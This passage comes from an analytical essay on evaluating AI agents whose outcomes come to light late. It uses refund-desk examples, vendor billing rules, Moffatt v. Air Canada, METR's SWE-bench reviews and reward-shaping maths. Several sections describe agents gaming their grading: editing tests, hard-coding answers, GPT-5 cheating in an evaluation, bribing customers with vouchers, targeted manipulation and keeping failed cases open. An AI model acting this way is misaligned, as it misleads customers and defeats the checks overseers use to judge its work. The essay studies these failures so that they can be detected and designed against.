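The newer bond is more likely to pay and costs less per dollar of expected payout. A stricter trigger would presumably have cost even less.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 at category 5, the highest category. On 7 November, the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. An outside company, AIR Worldwide, had checked the storm's path and pressure against the contract, using data from the US National Hurricane Center. The money arrived on 1 December, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025).

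The bond's trigger did not require anyone to agree on the damage first. An initial estimate of $8.8 billion for physical damage came out on 19 November. The Jamaica Observer (2026) reported that by March 2026 a fuller assessment, which included economic losses, had reached $12.2 billion. The bond covered only 1.2% of that because it was small relative to the losses, not because the trigger was faulty.

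A retailer could also score refunds with an automatic trigger, such as a check on the returned parcel's weight. That would catch empty boxes within days but miss a cracked hinge. Suppose 200 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, and only 50 of those involve a parcel of the wrong weight. The trigger would put the agent's accuracy at 95% instead of 80%. An agent rewarded for parcel weights could also learn to stop asking customers about damage.

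## Customer-service and coding agents: who decides that a task succeeded

Many companies that sell customer-service agents bill a retailer only for the cases their agent resolves. A case automatically counts as resolved if the customer says the answer helped, and usually also if the customer stops replying.

### What sellers count as resolved

Intercom charges $0.99 for each case that its agent, Fin, resolves, according to Fin's pricing page. A reply such as "Ok thanks" confirms the resolution. If the customer says nothing for 24 hours after Fin's last answer, Intercom assumes the case was resolved, even if the customer left in frustration. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

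Other sellers wait longer. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* sets the limit at 72 hours after the customer's last message and requires the agent to have shared a source or taken an action such as resetting a password. Zendesk also waits 72 hours, then has a language model check the conversation. Under pricing introduced in May 2026, a case that fails this check doesn't count against the retailer's allowance. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar check by a model. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* includes sales and "saved" cancellations among the results a buyer can pay for, although a customer who wanted to cancel may not see staying as a success.

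The contracts differ most when a customer comes back. Suppose an agent emails a customer on Monday that her refund will arrive in two days. It doesn't, and she replies to the email on Friday. Intercom would deduct its charge because she returned to the same conversation for more help. HubSpot would have marked the case resolved on Thursday, and her complaint wouldn't change that. If the agent then sent another answer that met the test, HubSpot would charge again. Zendesk's model would have read the conversation on Thursday, but the text alone can't show whether the money arrived.

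Even Intercom's deduction depends on where the customer complains. If she starts a new chat or goes to her card issuer, the original charge stands. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom also charges for a resolution when a customer asks for a person, if the retailer has set Fin to collect more information first and the customer gives up at that point.

### Contesting a charge

To contest a charge, the retailer first has to find the doubtful cases. Fin's performance reports link to the conversations behind each charge. Zendesk (2026) provides a list of counted resolutions with ticket numbers and dates, and keeps the data for up to two years.

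Buyers have a much shorter time to object. Zendesk (2025) requires them to dispute an invoice before payment is due, or within 30 days of the invoice if they pay immediately. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) make fees non-refundable unless the contract says otherwise, and require legal disputes to go to arbitration. They also forbid buyers to publish information about the service's performance, which may be one reason independent evidence on resolution rates is hard to find.

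A 30-day limit would have produced the wrong result in the headphones case. Suppose the seller had invoiced the retailer on 31 March. The retailer, whose inspector had blamed the customer for the crack, could have objected in good faith until 30 April. On 4 May, the card issuer ruled that the refund was right. Nobody would reopen an invoice over 99 cents, but a developer who finalized the agent's score on the same schedule would have recorded a good decision as an error.

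### Three verdicts on one conversation

Suppose a customer's $80 headphones fail after six weeks. The retailer refunds faulty goods for a year, but the agent mistakenly applies the 30-day limit for unwanted goods and offers a $20 voucher. The customer doesn't reply.

| Who judges | Basis for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of the agent | An answer followed by silence | Resolved |
| Retailer | Its refund rules and its costs | Wrong under the rules, but $60 cheaper |
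| Customer | Broken headphones and an unwanted voucher | Failed |

Unless someone rereads the conversation, the retailer sees only a closed ticket and a small bill, and it will probably never decide for itself whether the task succeeded.

Such cases can make a resolution rate very misleading. In another invented example, an agent answers 1,000 customers: 200 ask for a person, 100 say thanks and 700 go silent. Intercom's rule counts 800 cases as resolved, at a cost of $792. If 30% of the silent customers had given up, the agent helped only 590 people. Its success rate is then 59% instead of 80%, and each actual success cost $1.34.

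The retailer could estimate the missing figure by contacting 100 randomly chosen silent customers, which would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points. People who ignored the agent may ignore the survey too, so the retailer should also have someone check those conversations against its rules.

These contracts don't show that sellers train their agents on billing results, but doing so would create bad incentives. When a customer doesn't respond, Intercom charges $0.99 if Fin guessed at an answer and nothing if it asked a clarifying question, so an agent rewarded by revenue would learn to guess. Intercom also charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a sales prospect meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that the prospect doesn't, so the same agent would learn to approve doubtful prospects.

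### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but Air Canada refused.

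The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link the chatbot provided. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract, but that defence failed because the airline didn't submit them.

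Moffatt had to show that the claim was more likely true than not, and had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

If Moffatt asked the chatbot nothing else, a 24-hour rule would have counted the conversation as resolved on 12 November, the day of the first flight. The ruling came 15 months later, but a developer could have scored the answer sooner. On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". After that, the parties disputed who should pay, not whether the chatbot had described the policy correctly.

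The amount awarded is less reliable than the verdict, because the tribunal made two $10 arithmetic mistakes. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare with taxes and charges comes to $464.23, not $474.23. On the tribunal's own reasoning, Moffatt should have received $670.88 in damages. A developer who used the award to measure the cost of the chatbot's error would repeat both mistakes.

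### Feedback after the consequences

A customer like Moffatt might have given the chatbot a good rating on the day. Liang and colleagues tried to correct for this in training without waiting for real consequences. Their shopping assistant led to far fewer regretted purchases when trained on hindsight ratings instead of immediate ones.

The hindsight training worked like this:

1. A language model playing a customer talks to the assistant about three products and decides whether to buy one.
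2. A simulator reveals the consequence, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer needed.
3. The simulated customer compares two such conversations and picks the one that served it better.
4. The training program makes the assistant more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversation.

The version trained on immediate feedback skipped the second step. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, with a language model supplying all the feedback. They then tested the shopping assistant on real people, and ran a separate study of how well the model's feedback matched people's.

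They also measured how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 product would do scores 0.8. In the test with 200 people, the assistant trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, and the one trained with hindsight averaged 0.43.

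The method depends on simulating outcomes without relying on the assistant's claims. If the simulator accepted the assistant's false claim that a television had 8K resolution, the simulated customer would be happy and the lie would earn a high reward. A returns desk would therefore have to use its payment records, not the agent's promise, to predict when a refund will arrive.

In a follow-up, Liang and colleagues gave the shopping assistants general tests of honesty and accuracy. Training with hindsight had a modest benefit outside shopping too. On one set of tests for made-up information, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

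In the human test, hindsight helped only buyers, who found out whether their product was suitable. People who bought nothing got no new information, so their second ratings couldn't reflect whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Customers who are wrongly refused a refund and accept the decision also learn nothing that would reveal the mistake.

### Code that passes the tests

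A program can run a coding agent's code and check the results, which seems to make software easier to grade. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs the tests that came with the original human solution. But a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about whether they can understand and maintain the code.

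METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The researchers randomly picked one attempt per task and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. They checked for five kinds of fault: errors in the main function, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other weaknesses in the code. The agents often got the main function right, but every attempt had at least three of the five faults, according to METR's posts on Lightnews (2025).

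That study was small, and METR's own staff did the judging. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the projects as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Some rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

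Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, as a baseline. If, for example, they accept 70% of those patches and 35% of the agents' patches, the agents' adjusted rate is 35 ÷ 70 = 50%. Without the baseline, the reviewers' inconsistency would count against the agents.

The test conditions partly explain the gap. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current models may have a different rejection rate.

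Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. If a test calls a new function by the name the original developer chose, such as "check_date", an equally good patch that uses another name will fail. A review of only the patches that passed would miss this kind of error.

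### Reversals and bug reports

A maintainer judges the code when the agent submits it, but some faults appear only after people have used it for weeks. A later bug report or reverted change can reveal a failure that both the tests and the maintainer missed.

A patch can be sound even if it is later reversed or linked to a bug. The project's plans may have changed, or the bug may come from the way the patch interacts with another one. Older patches have also had more time to attract bug reports, so a developer should compare patches of the same age.

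Usage matters even more. Suppose one agent's 100 accepted patches contain 10 faults, all in code that thousands of people use every day, and users report 8 of them. Another agent's 100 patches contain 20 faults in rarely used code, and users report 4. Judged by user reports, the second agent appears to make half as many mistakes as the first, when it actually makes twice as many. Assigning tasks to the two agents at random would remove most of this bias. The developer could also have someone inspect a random sample of patches with no complaints.

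### Agents that cheat on graded tasks

Graders' mistakes can be accidental, but a coding agent can also cause them, for example by editing the tests or writing a program that returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of the model cheating during an evaluation.

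Cheating can distort a comparison between agents. If one agent passes 70 of 100 tasks but cheated on 20 of those 70, and another passes 60 without cheating, the first agent will score higher even though it passed only 50 honestly.

Rare cheating is hard to detect in a small audit. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, a perfect check of 100 random runs has only a 63% chance of finding even one case. The developer would need to check about 300 runs for a 95% chance.

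### What a later check can catch

A program that only returns the answers to known tests will fail when a user enters something else. That failure doesn't depend on the original grader, so an agent that has learned to pass the tests this way hasn't necessarily learned to avoid bug reports. Similarly, a support agent that has learned to end conversations by falsely promising refunds won't necessarily score well if the retailer later checks whether the refunds arrived.

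For training, the average penalty from the later check must also be larger than the agent's average gain from cheating. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and cheating always passes. The developer audits 10% of tasks and subtracts a penalty, K, whenever the audit finds cheating. If the audit finds all the cheating in those tasks, cheating earns 1 − 0.1K on average, which is less than the honest average of 0.6 only when K is above 4. If it finds only half, K has to be above 8.

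Large penalties on a few attempts can make training unstable, as Bansal and colleagues found with crashes in their simulated wholesale business. Auditing more tasks is safer, because if a check covered 40% of tasks and caught every case, the penalty would need to be just over 1.

A later check won't help if the agent can influence it too, for example by giving the customer a well-timed voucher. It also won't undo the harm if the agent has deleted a customer's data or leaked a password, so the developer has to block such actions in advance.

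Waiting also doesn't help when no later event reveals the failure. If the customer with the $20 voucher never complains, reopens the ticket or contacts her card issuer, her case will look the same after nine weeks as after three days. Someone who compared the conversation with the retailer's refund rules could have found the mistake on the first day.

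## One agent scored by each method

This section applies each method to the same week of decisions by a returns agent. The agent and all its figures are invented. It decides 1,000 refund requests that week, and 700 of its decisions are right under the retailer's rules. The retailer doesn't know how many are right and has to estimate the number as evidence comes in.

By day 14, the retailer has confirmed 80% of the successes, mostly through inspections, but only 20% of the failures. Failures take longer to surface, often through a complaint or a card dispute.

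| | True total | Confirmed by day 14 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 700 | 560 | 140 |
| Failures | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |

If the retailer counts only the known cases, the success rate is 560 ÷ 620, or 90%.

### Correcting the day-14 count

The retailer can correct this if it knows how quickly successes and failures usually come to light. It can learn that from earlier tasks that are now closed, by checking which of their outcomes it knew on day 14. If the shares were 80% and 20%, it divides by them:

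560 ÷ 0.8 = 700 successes

60 ÷ 0.2 = 300 failures

Each confirmed success counts as 1.25 tasks and each confirmed failure as 5, so these weights are in effect development factors.

The retailer also needs to know how far off the corrected rate could be. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for correcting the scores of a language model that sometimes misjudges answers. It also works here if we treat "confirmed as a success by day 14" as the judge's verdict. This judge misses 20% of successes but never passes a failure, which simplifies the formula. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

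[p(1 − p) ÷ n + r²s(1 − s) ÷ m] ÷ s²

Here p is the share of tasks confirmed as successes (0.56), n is the number of tasks (1,000), r is the corrected success rate (0.7), s is the share of successes normally confirmed by day 14 (0.8), and m is the number of earlier successes used to estimate s. If m is 200, the variance is 0.000998 and the standard error is 3.2 percentage points.

| Evidence | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
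|---|---|---|
| Known cases on day 14, uncorrected | 90.3% | 88.0% to 92.6% |
| Corrected, with s learned from 200 earlier successes | 70% | 63.8% to 76.2% |
| Corrected, with s known exactly | 70% | 66.2% to 73.8% |
| All 1,000 true outcomes | 70% | 67.2% to 72.8% |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval and is wrong by 20 points. Most of the extra uncertainty in the second row comes from having only 200 earlier successes, so adding more closed tasks would help more than adding new tasks.

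### If the shares have changed

Suppose the warehouse falls behind and confirms only 70% of successes by day 14. The retailer sees 490 successes, divides by the old share of 0.8, and estimates 613. Its estimate of failures is still 300, so the two estimates add up to 913 instead of 1,000. That gap is a useful warning, although it is only 2.4 standard errors even if the retailer knew the old shares exactly.

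Some changes in the agent don't show up in the day-14 counts. Suppose a new version makes 400 mistakes instead of 300. It asks customers to confirm that they're happy, so 93.3% of its successes are known by day 14. Its reassuring messages also delay complaints, so only 15% of its failures have surfaced by then. The retailer again sees 560 successes and 60 failures and estimates a success rate of 70%, but the true rate is 60%. No calculation using the day-14 counts can distinguish the two versions.

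*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that language-model judges have the same problem. A judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, so evaluators shouldn't apply a correction learned on one model to another without a good reason. The retailer would need to follow some of the new version's tasks to the end, or audit a random sample of them, before trusting the old shares.

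### Bounds for the disputed tasks

By day 60, the retailer and its customers agree that 670 tasks succeeded and 280 failed, but they still dispute the other 50. The success rate is 67% if all the disputed tasks failed and 72% if they all succeeded. The true rate is in this range, provided the agreed outcomes are right.

The width of the range is always the share of tasks without an agreed outcome, here 5%. On day 14, the same method would have given a range of 56% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too conservative.

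Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defends bounds against researchers who prefer a single number. He argues that a precise figure often depends on assumptions that people have reason to reject, while conclusions from weaker assumptions can win wide agreement. Here, the retailer and its customers could both accept "67% to 72%" without agreeing on any disputed case. Leaving out the disputes would give 670 ÷ 950, or 70.5%, but that figure assumes disputed decisions are right as often as the others.

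Bounds may also be enough for a decision. If the retailer will keep the agent as long as its success rate is above 65%, it can decide without settling the disputes, but if the threshold is 70%, it needs to settle them first.

### Reviewing a random sample

To narrow the range, the retailer asks a panel to review 20 of the 50 disputed tasks, chosen at random. The panel finds 12 successes, or 60%. Applying that rate to all 50 gives 30 successes, so the estimate is (670 + 30) ÷ 1,000 = 70%.

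A sample of 20 is small. Lee and colleagues' intervals use a standard adjustment that adds two successes and two failures before calculating the margin of error. Here that gives 14 out of 24, or 58%, with a margin of about 20 percentage points. So between 19 and 39 of the disputed tasks were probably successes, which puts the overall rate between 68.9% and 70.9%. This range is slightly too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for the panel having already reviewed two-fifths of the disputes.

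The panel's mistakes barely change the overall estimate, though a wrong verdict still matters to the customer concerned. If the panel judged successes and failures correctly only 80% of the time, the corrected share of successes would be (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 67%, and the overall estimate would rise from 70% to 70.3%.

The sample has to be random, though. If customers chose which cases went to the panel, they would pick their strongest ones. Sending the panel only the cases on which model judges disagree might correct more individual marks, but those 20 cases wouldn't be typical of the 50.

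Mistakes among the agreed outcomes could do more harm than the disputes. Suppose 5% of the 670 agreed successes were refunds the retailer should never have paid, and nobody noticed. The true rate would then be about 66.6%, below the supposed minimum of 67%, so the retailer should have the panel check some undisputed tasks too.

### Scoring the agent's forecasts

Suppose the agent also stated, when it finished each task, the chance that its decision was right. If it had learned from the retailer's uncorrected day-14 figures, it might have said 90% every time. Its average Brier score would be:

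(0.7 × 0.1²) + (0.3 × 0.9²) = 0.25

Saying 70% every time would have given it a better score:

(0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.21

But a retailer that scored only the known cases on day 14 would have reached the opposite conclusion.

| When and how the retailer scores | Always 90% | Always 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14, known cases only | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Day 14, with the weights of 1.25 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
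| Day 60, lowest and highest possible scores | 0.234 to 0.274 | 0.202 to 0.222 |
| All true outcomes | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On day 60, the worst possible score for the 70% forecast is better than the best possible score for the 90% forecast, so the retailer can rank the two forecasts without resolving any disputes.

A constant 70% forecast is calibrated but doesn't show which decisions to check. Suppose the agent could divide its tasks into 500 easy ones, with a 90% chance of success, and 500 hard ones, with a 50% chance. It would still get 700 right, but its Brier score would improve to 0.17, and a reviewer would know to check the hard tasks first.

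Real agents have been far more overconfident than this one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked each model to review its own patches and estimate the chance that they worked.

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
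| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models may do better. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction only lowered the forecasts for good and bad patches by about the same amount. Adjusting its original forecasts to match past results worked better.

### Why decisions and forecasts need separate scores

An agent that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in each answer has a Brier score of 0.21. An agent that is right only 30% of the time gets the same score if it states 30% confidence, so the success rate needs a separate score.

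Rewarding an agent only for its forecasts during training would encourage it to give refunds it knows are wrong, because their results are easy to predict. Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that even an agent that only gives advice, if rewarded for accuracy, gains by steering people towards actions with predictable results.

The forecast can also change the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when this happens. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a model in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose inspectors check a parcel less carefully when they see a confident forecast. The chance that they approve the refund starts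 at 70% and moves a quarter of the way towards the agent's forecast. Under Chan's formula, the agent gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting 80%, which raises the chance of approval to 72.5%. That score is 0.205, compared with 0.210 for forecasting 70%. The retailer can prevent this by hiding the forecasts from the inspectors.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, analyzes how to pay one expert for both a recommendation and a forecast. Oesterheld suggests a simpler arrangement in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *conditional prediction with zero sum training solves self*. One predictor recommends an action and is rewarded according to the result. Another forecasts that result and is scored with a proper scoring rule. The retailer could likewise reward the returns agent for good decisions and train a separate model to forecast their results.

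If one agent has to do both, the developer can add the two scores together, provided success is worth enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the chance of being correct is p and the model states it honestly, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected score rises with p, so the model scores higher by getting more answers right. If a correct answer earned only 0.1 points, a model that reports its true 80% chance of success would have an expected score of 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08. It would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which scores 0.

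In Damani and colleagues' tests on questions that required combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 when only correctness was rewarded. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with correctness alone. Other ways of combining correctness and confidence are less safe. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied rewards in which the value of a correct answer can depend on the stated confidence, and found that models exploited them on practical datasets.

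### A reward in two parts

The retailer would like to start training before day 60. It can pay part of the reward early, using a prediction, and settle the difference later. Let V be the predicted chance of success when the agent finishes a task, and let Y be the outcome, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure. The retailer pays V immediately and Y − V when the case closes. The total is:

V + (Y − V) = Y

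If V is 0.7, a success earns 0.7 and then another 0.3, for a total of 1. A failure earns 0.7 and then loses it. If the prediction changes while the case is open, the retailer can pay each change as it happens, much as RUDDER does. With invented predictions, the headphones refund would work like this:

| Date | Event | New prediction or outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent pays the refund | 0.8 | +0.8 |
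| 16 March | The inspector blames the customer | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 20 March | The customer disputes the charge | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 4 May | The card issuer finds for the customer | 1 | +0.5 |
| | | Total | 1.0 |

This is a version of potential-based reward shaping, a method that adds early rewards without changing which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives an example of why the later deduction matters. In the 1990s, researchers rewarded an agent for progress as it learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. Circling would have brought no advantage if the researchers had deducted as much for moving away from the goal as they gave for moving towards it.

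Early rewards help only if the prediction V depends on what the agent did. If V is 0.7 for every task, good and bad decisions get the same reward. A more useful model might predict 0.9 for a refund issued after a proper eligibility check and 0.4 for a refund issued without that check.

Discounting later rewards also changes the sum. If training discounts them by 1% a day, a deduction on day 60 counts for only 55% of its original value, so a failed task with a V of 0.7 keeps a reward of 0.7 − (0.55 × 0.7) = 0.32. The retailer can either avoid discounting or increase the deduction to compensate, as the standard shaping formula does.

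Cases that never close cause a similar error. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the prediction must go to zero at the end of a task. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that part of the early reward can remain when a time limit cuts a task short. If the retailer stops following disputes after 90 days and never deducts V, a failure still in dispute scores 0.7, while one the agent admits scores 0, so the agent would learn to keep bad cases open. The retailer should deduct V at the deadline and replace it with a ruling or a cautious estimate.

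Even when the rewards add up to the right total, their effects on training may not cancel exactly. The early reward changes the agent in March, but the correction arrives in May, when it is stale training data for a newer version of the agent. Bahrpeyma notes that the mathematical guarantee covers which policies are best, not how an agent learns. The guarantee is also much weaker if the developer keeps revising V using the agent's own behaviour.

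### If the agent can influence V or the resolver

Suppose a model computes V from the conversation, and a reassuring message raises V from 0.7 to 0.9 without improving the decision. The agent gains nothing overall, because it loses the extra 0.2 when the case closes. But for the first 60 days, training includes the extra rewards and none of the deductions, so by the time the first deduction arrives, the agent could have learned to reassure every customer. Using the agent's own forecast as V would be worse, since it could forecast 100% every time.

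The retailer should therefore calculate V from records the agent can't edit, such as order histories and parcel scans. Liang and colleagues similarly simulated outcomes without relying on their shopping assistant's claims.

If the agent can influence the resolver, Y itself can be wrong. Suppose the agent offers vouchers to 100 customers whose refunds it wrongly refused, and they drop their complaints. The retailer now records 800 successes instead of 700. The payments still add up to Y in every case, and a V model trained on these records will learn to predict an 80% success rate. Its predictions will match the recorded outcomes, so nothing in the accounts will reveal the error.

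The agent doesn't need to influence everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained on simulated user feedback could learn to manipulate only the users whose feedback was easy to game, even if they were a very small minority. A random audit could easily miss those users, so the retailer should also check cases in which a customer withdrew a complaint after talking to the agent. The reviewer should be someone the agent can't contact.

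### Comparing the approaches

Markets also give participants an incentive to interfere with the outcome. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out that if a company runs an internal market on whether a product will launch successfully, an employee could profit by betting against the launch and sabotaging it. An agent allowed to bet on its own refunds would have the same opportunity.

Appraising all 50 disputed refunds would cost too much. If each refund is worth $80, they total $4,000, but the appraisals would cost the retailer $28,350 at the average price Texas insurers paid for car appraisals. Reviewing a sample of 20 is enough to score the agent, but it leaves 30 customers without a decision.

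The table uses figures from the actual cases where they exist. The insurance column covers appraisal rather than reserves, because reserves are used to estimate totals and don't settle individual claims.

| | Delayed-reward learning | Tournament scoring | Market resolution | Insurance appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Stored attempts that the developer can match to later outcomes | Probabilities for many questions with clear deadlines | Written rules, a proposed answer and impartial voters | A covered claim, evidence of the loss and independent appraisers |
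| Delay | About a day in FutureWorld, nine weeks for the headphones refund | An average of 102 days per question in the Good Judgment Project | Two hours without a dispute on Polymarket, four to six days with a vote | A median of 74 days for Texas homes, or 193 with an umpire |
| Cost | Storage, computing and audits | Forecasters' time and the work of writing and resolving questions | Usually a $750 bond, which the losing side forfeits | An average of $2,840 to the insurer per home appraisal, plus the customer's costs |
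| Who can challenge | Nobody, unless the developer provides an appeal | Forecasters can object, but the organisers decide | Anyone who puts up a bond | The customer or the insurer |
| How it fails | The agent learns from outdated behaviour or games an early measurement | A single prize rewards exaggeration, and annulled questions distort scores | Voters follow the expected majority or their own bets, and traders may influence the event | Small claims cost too much to appraise, and appraisers may take sides |
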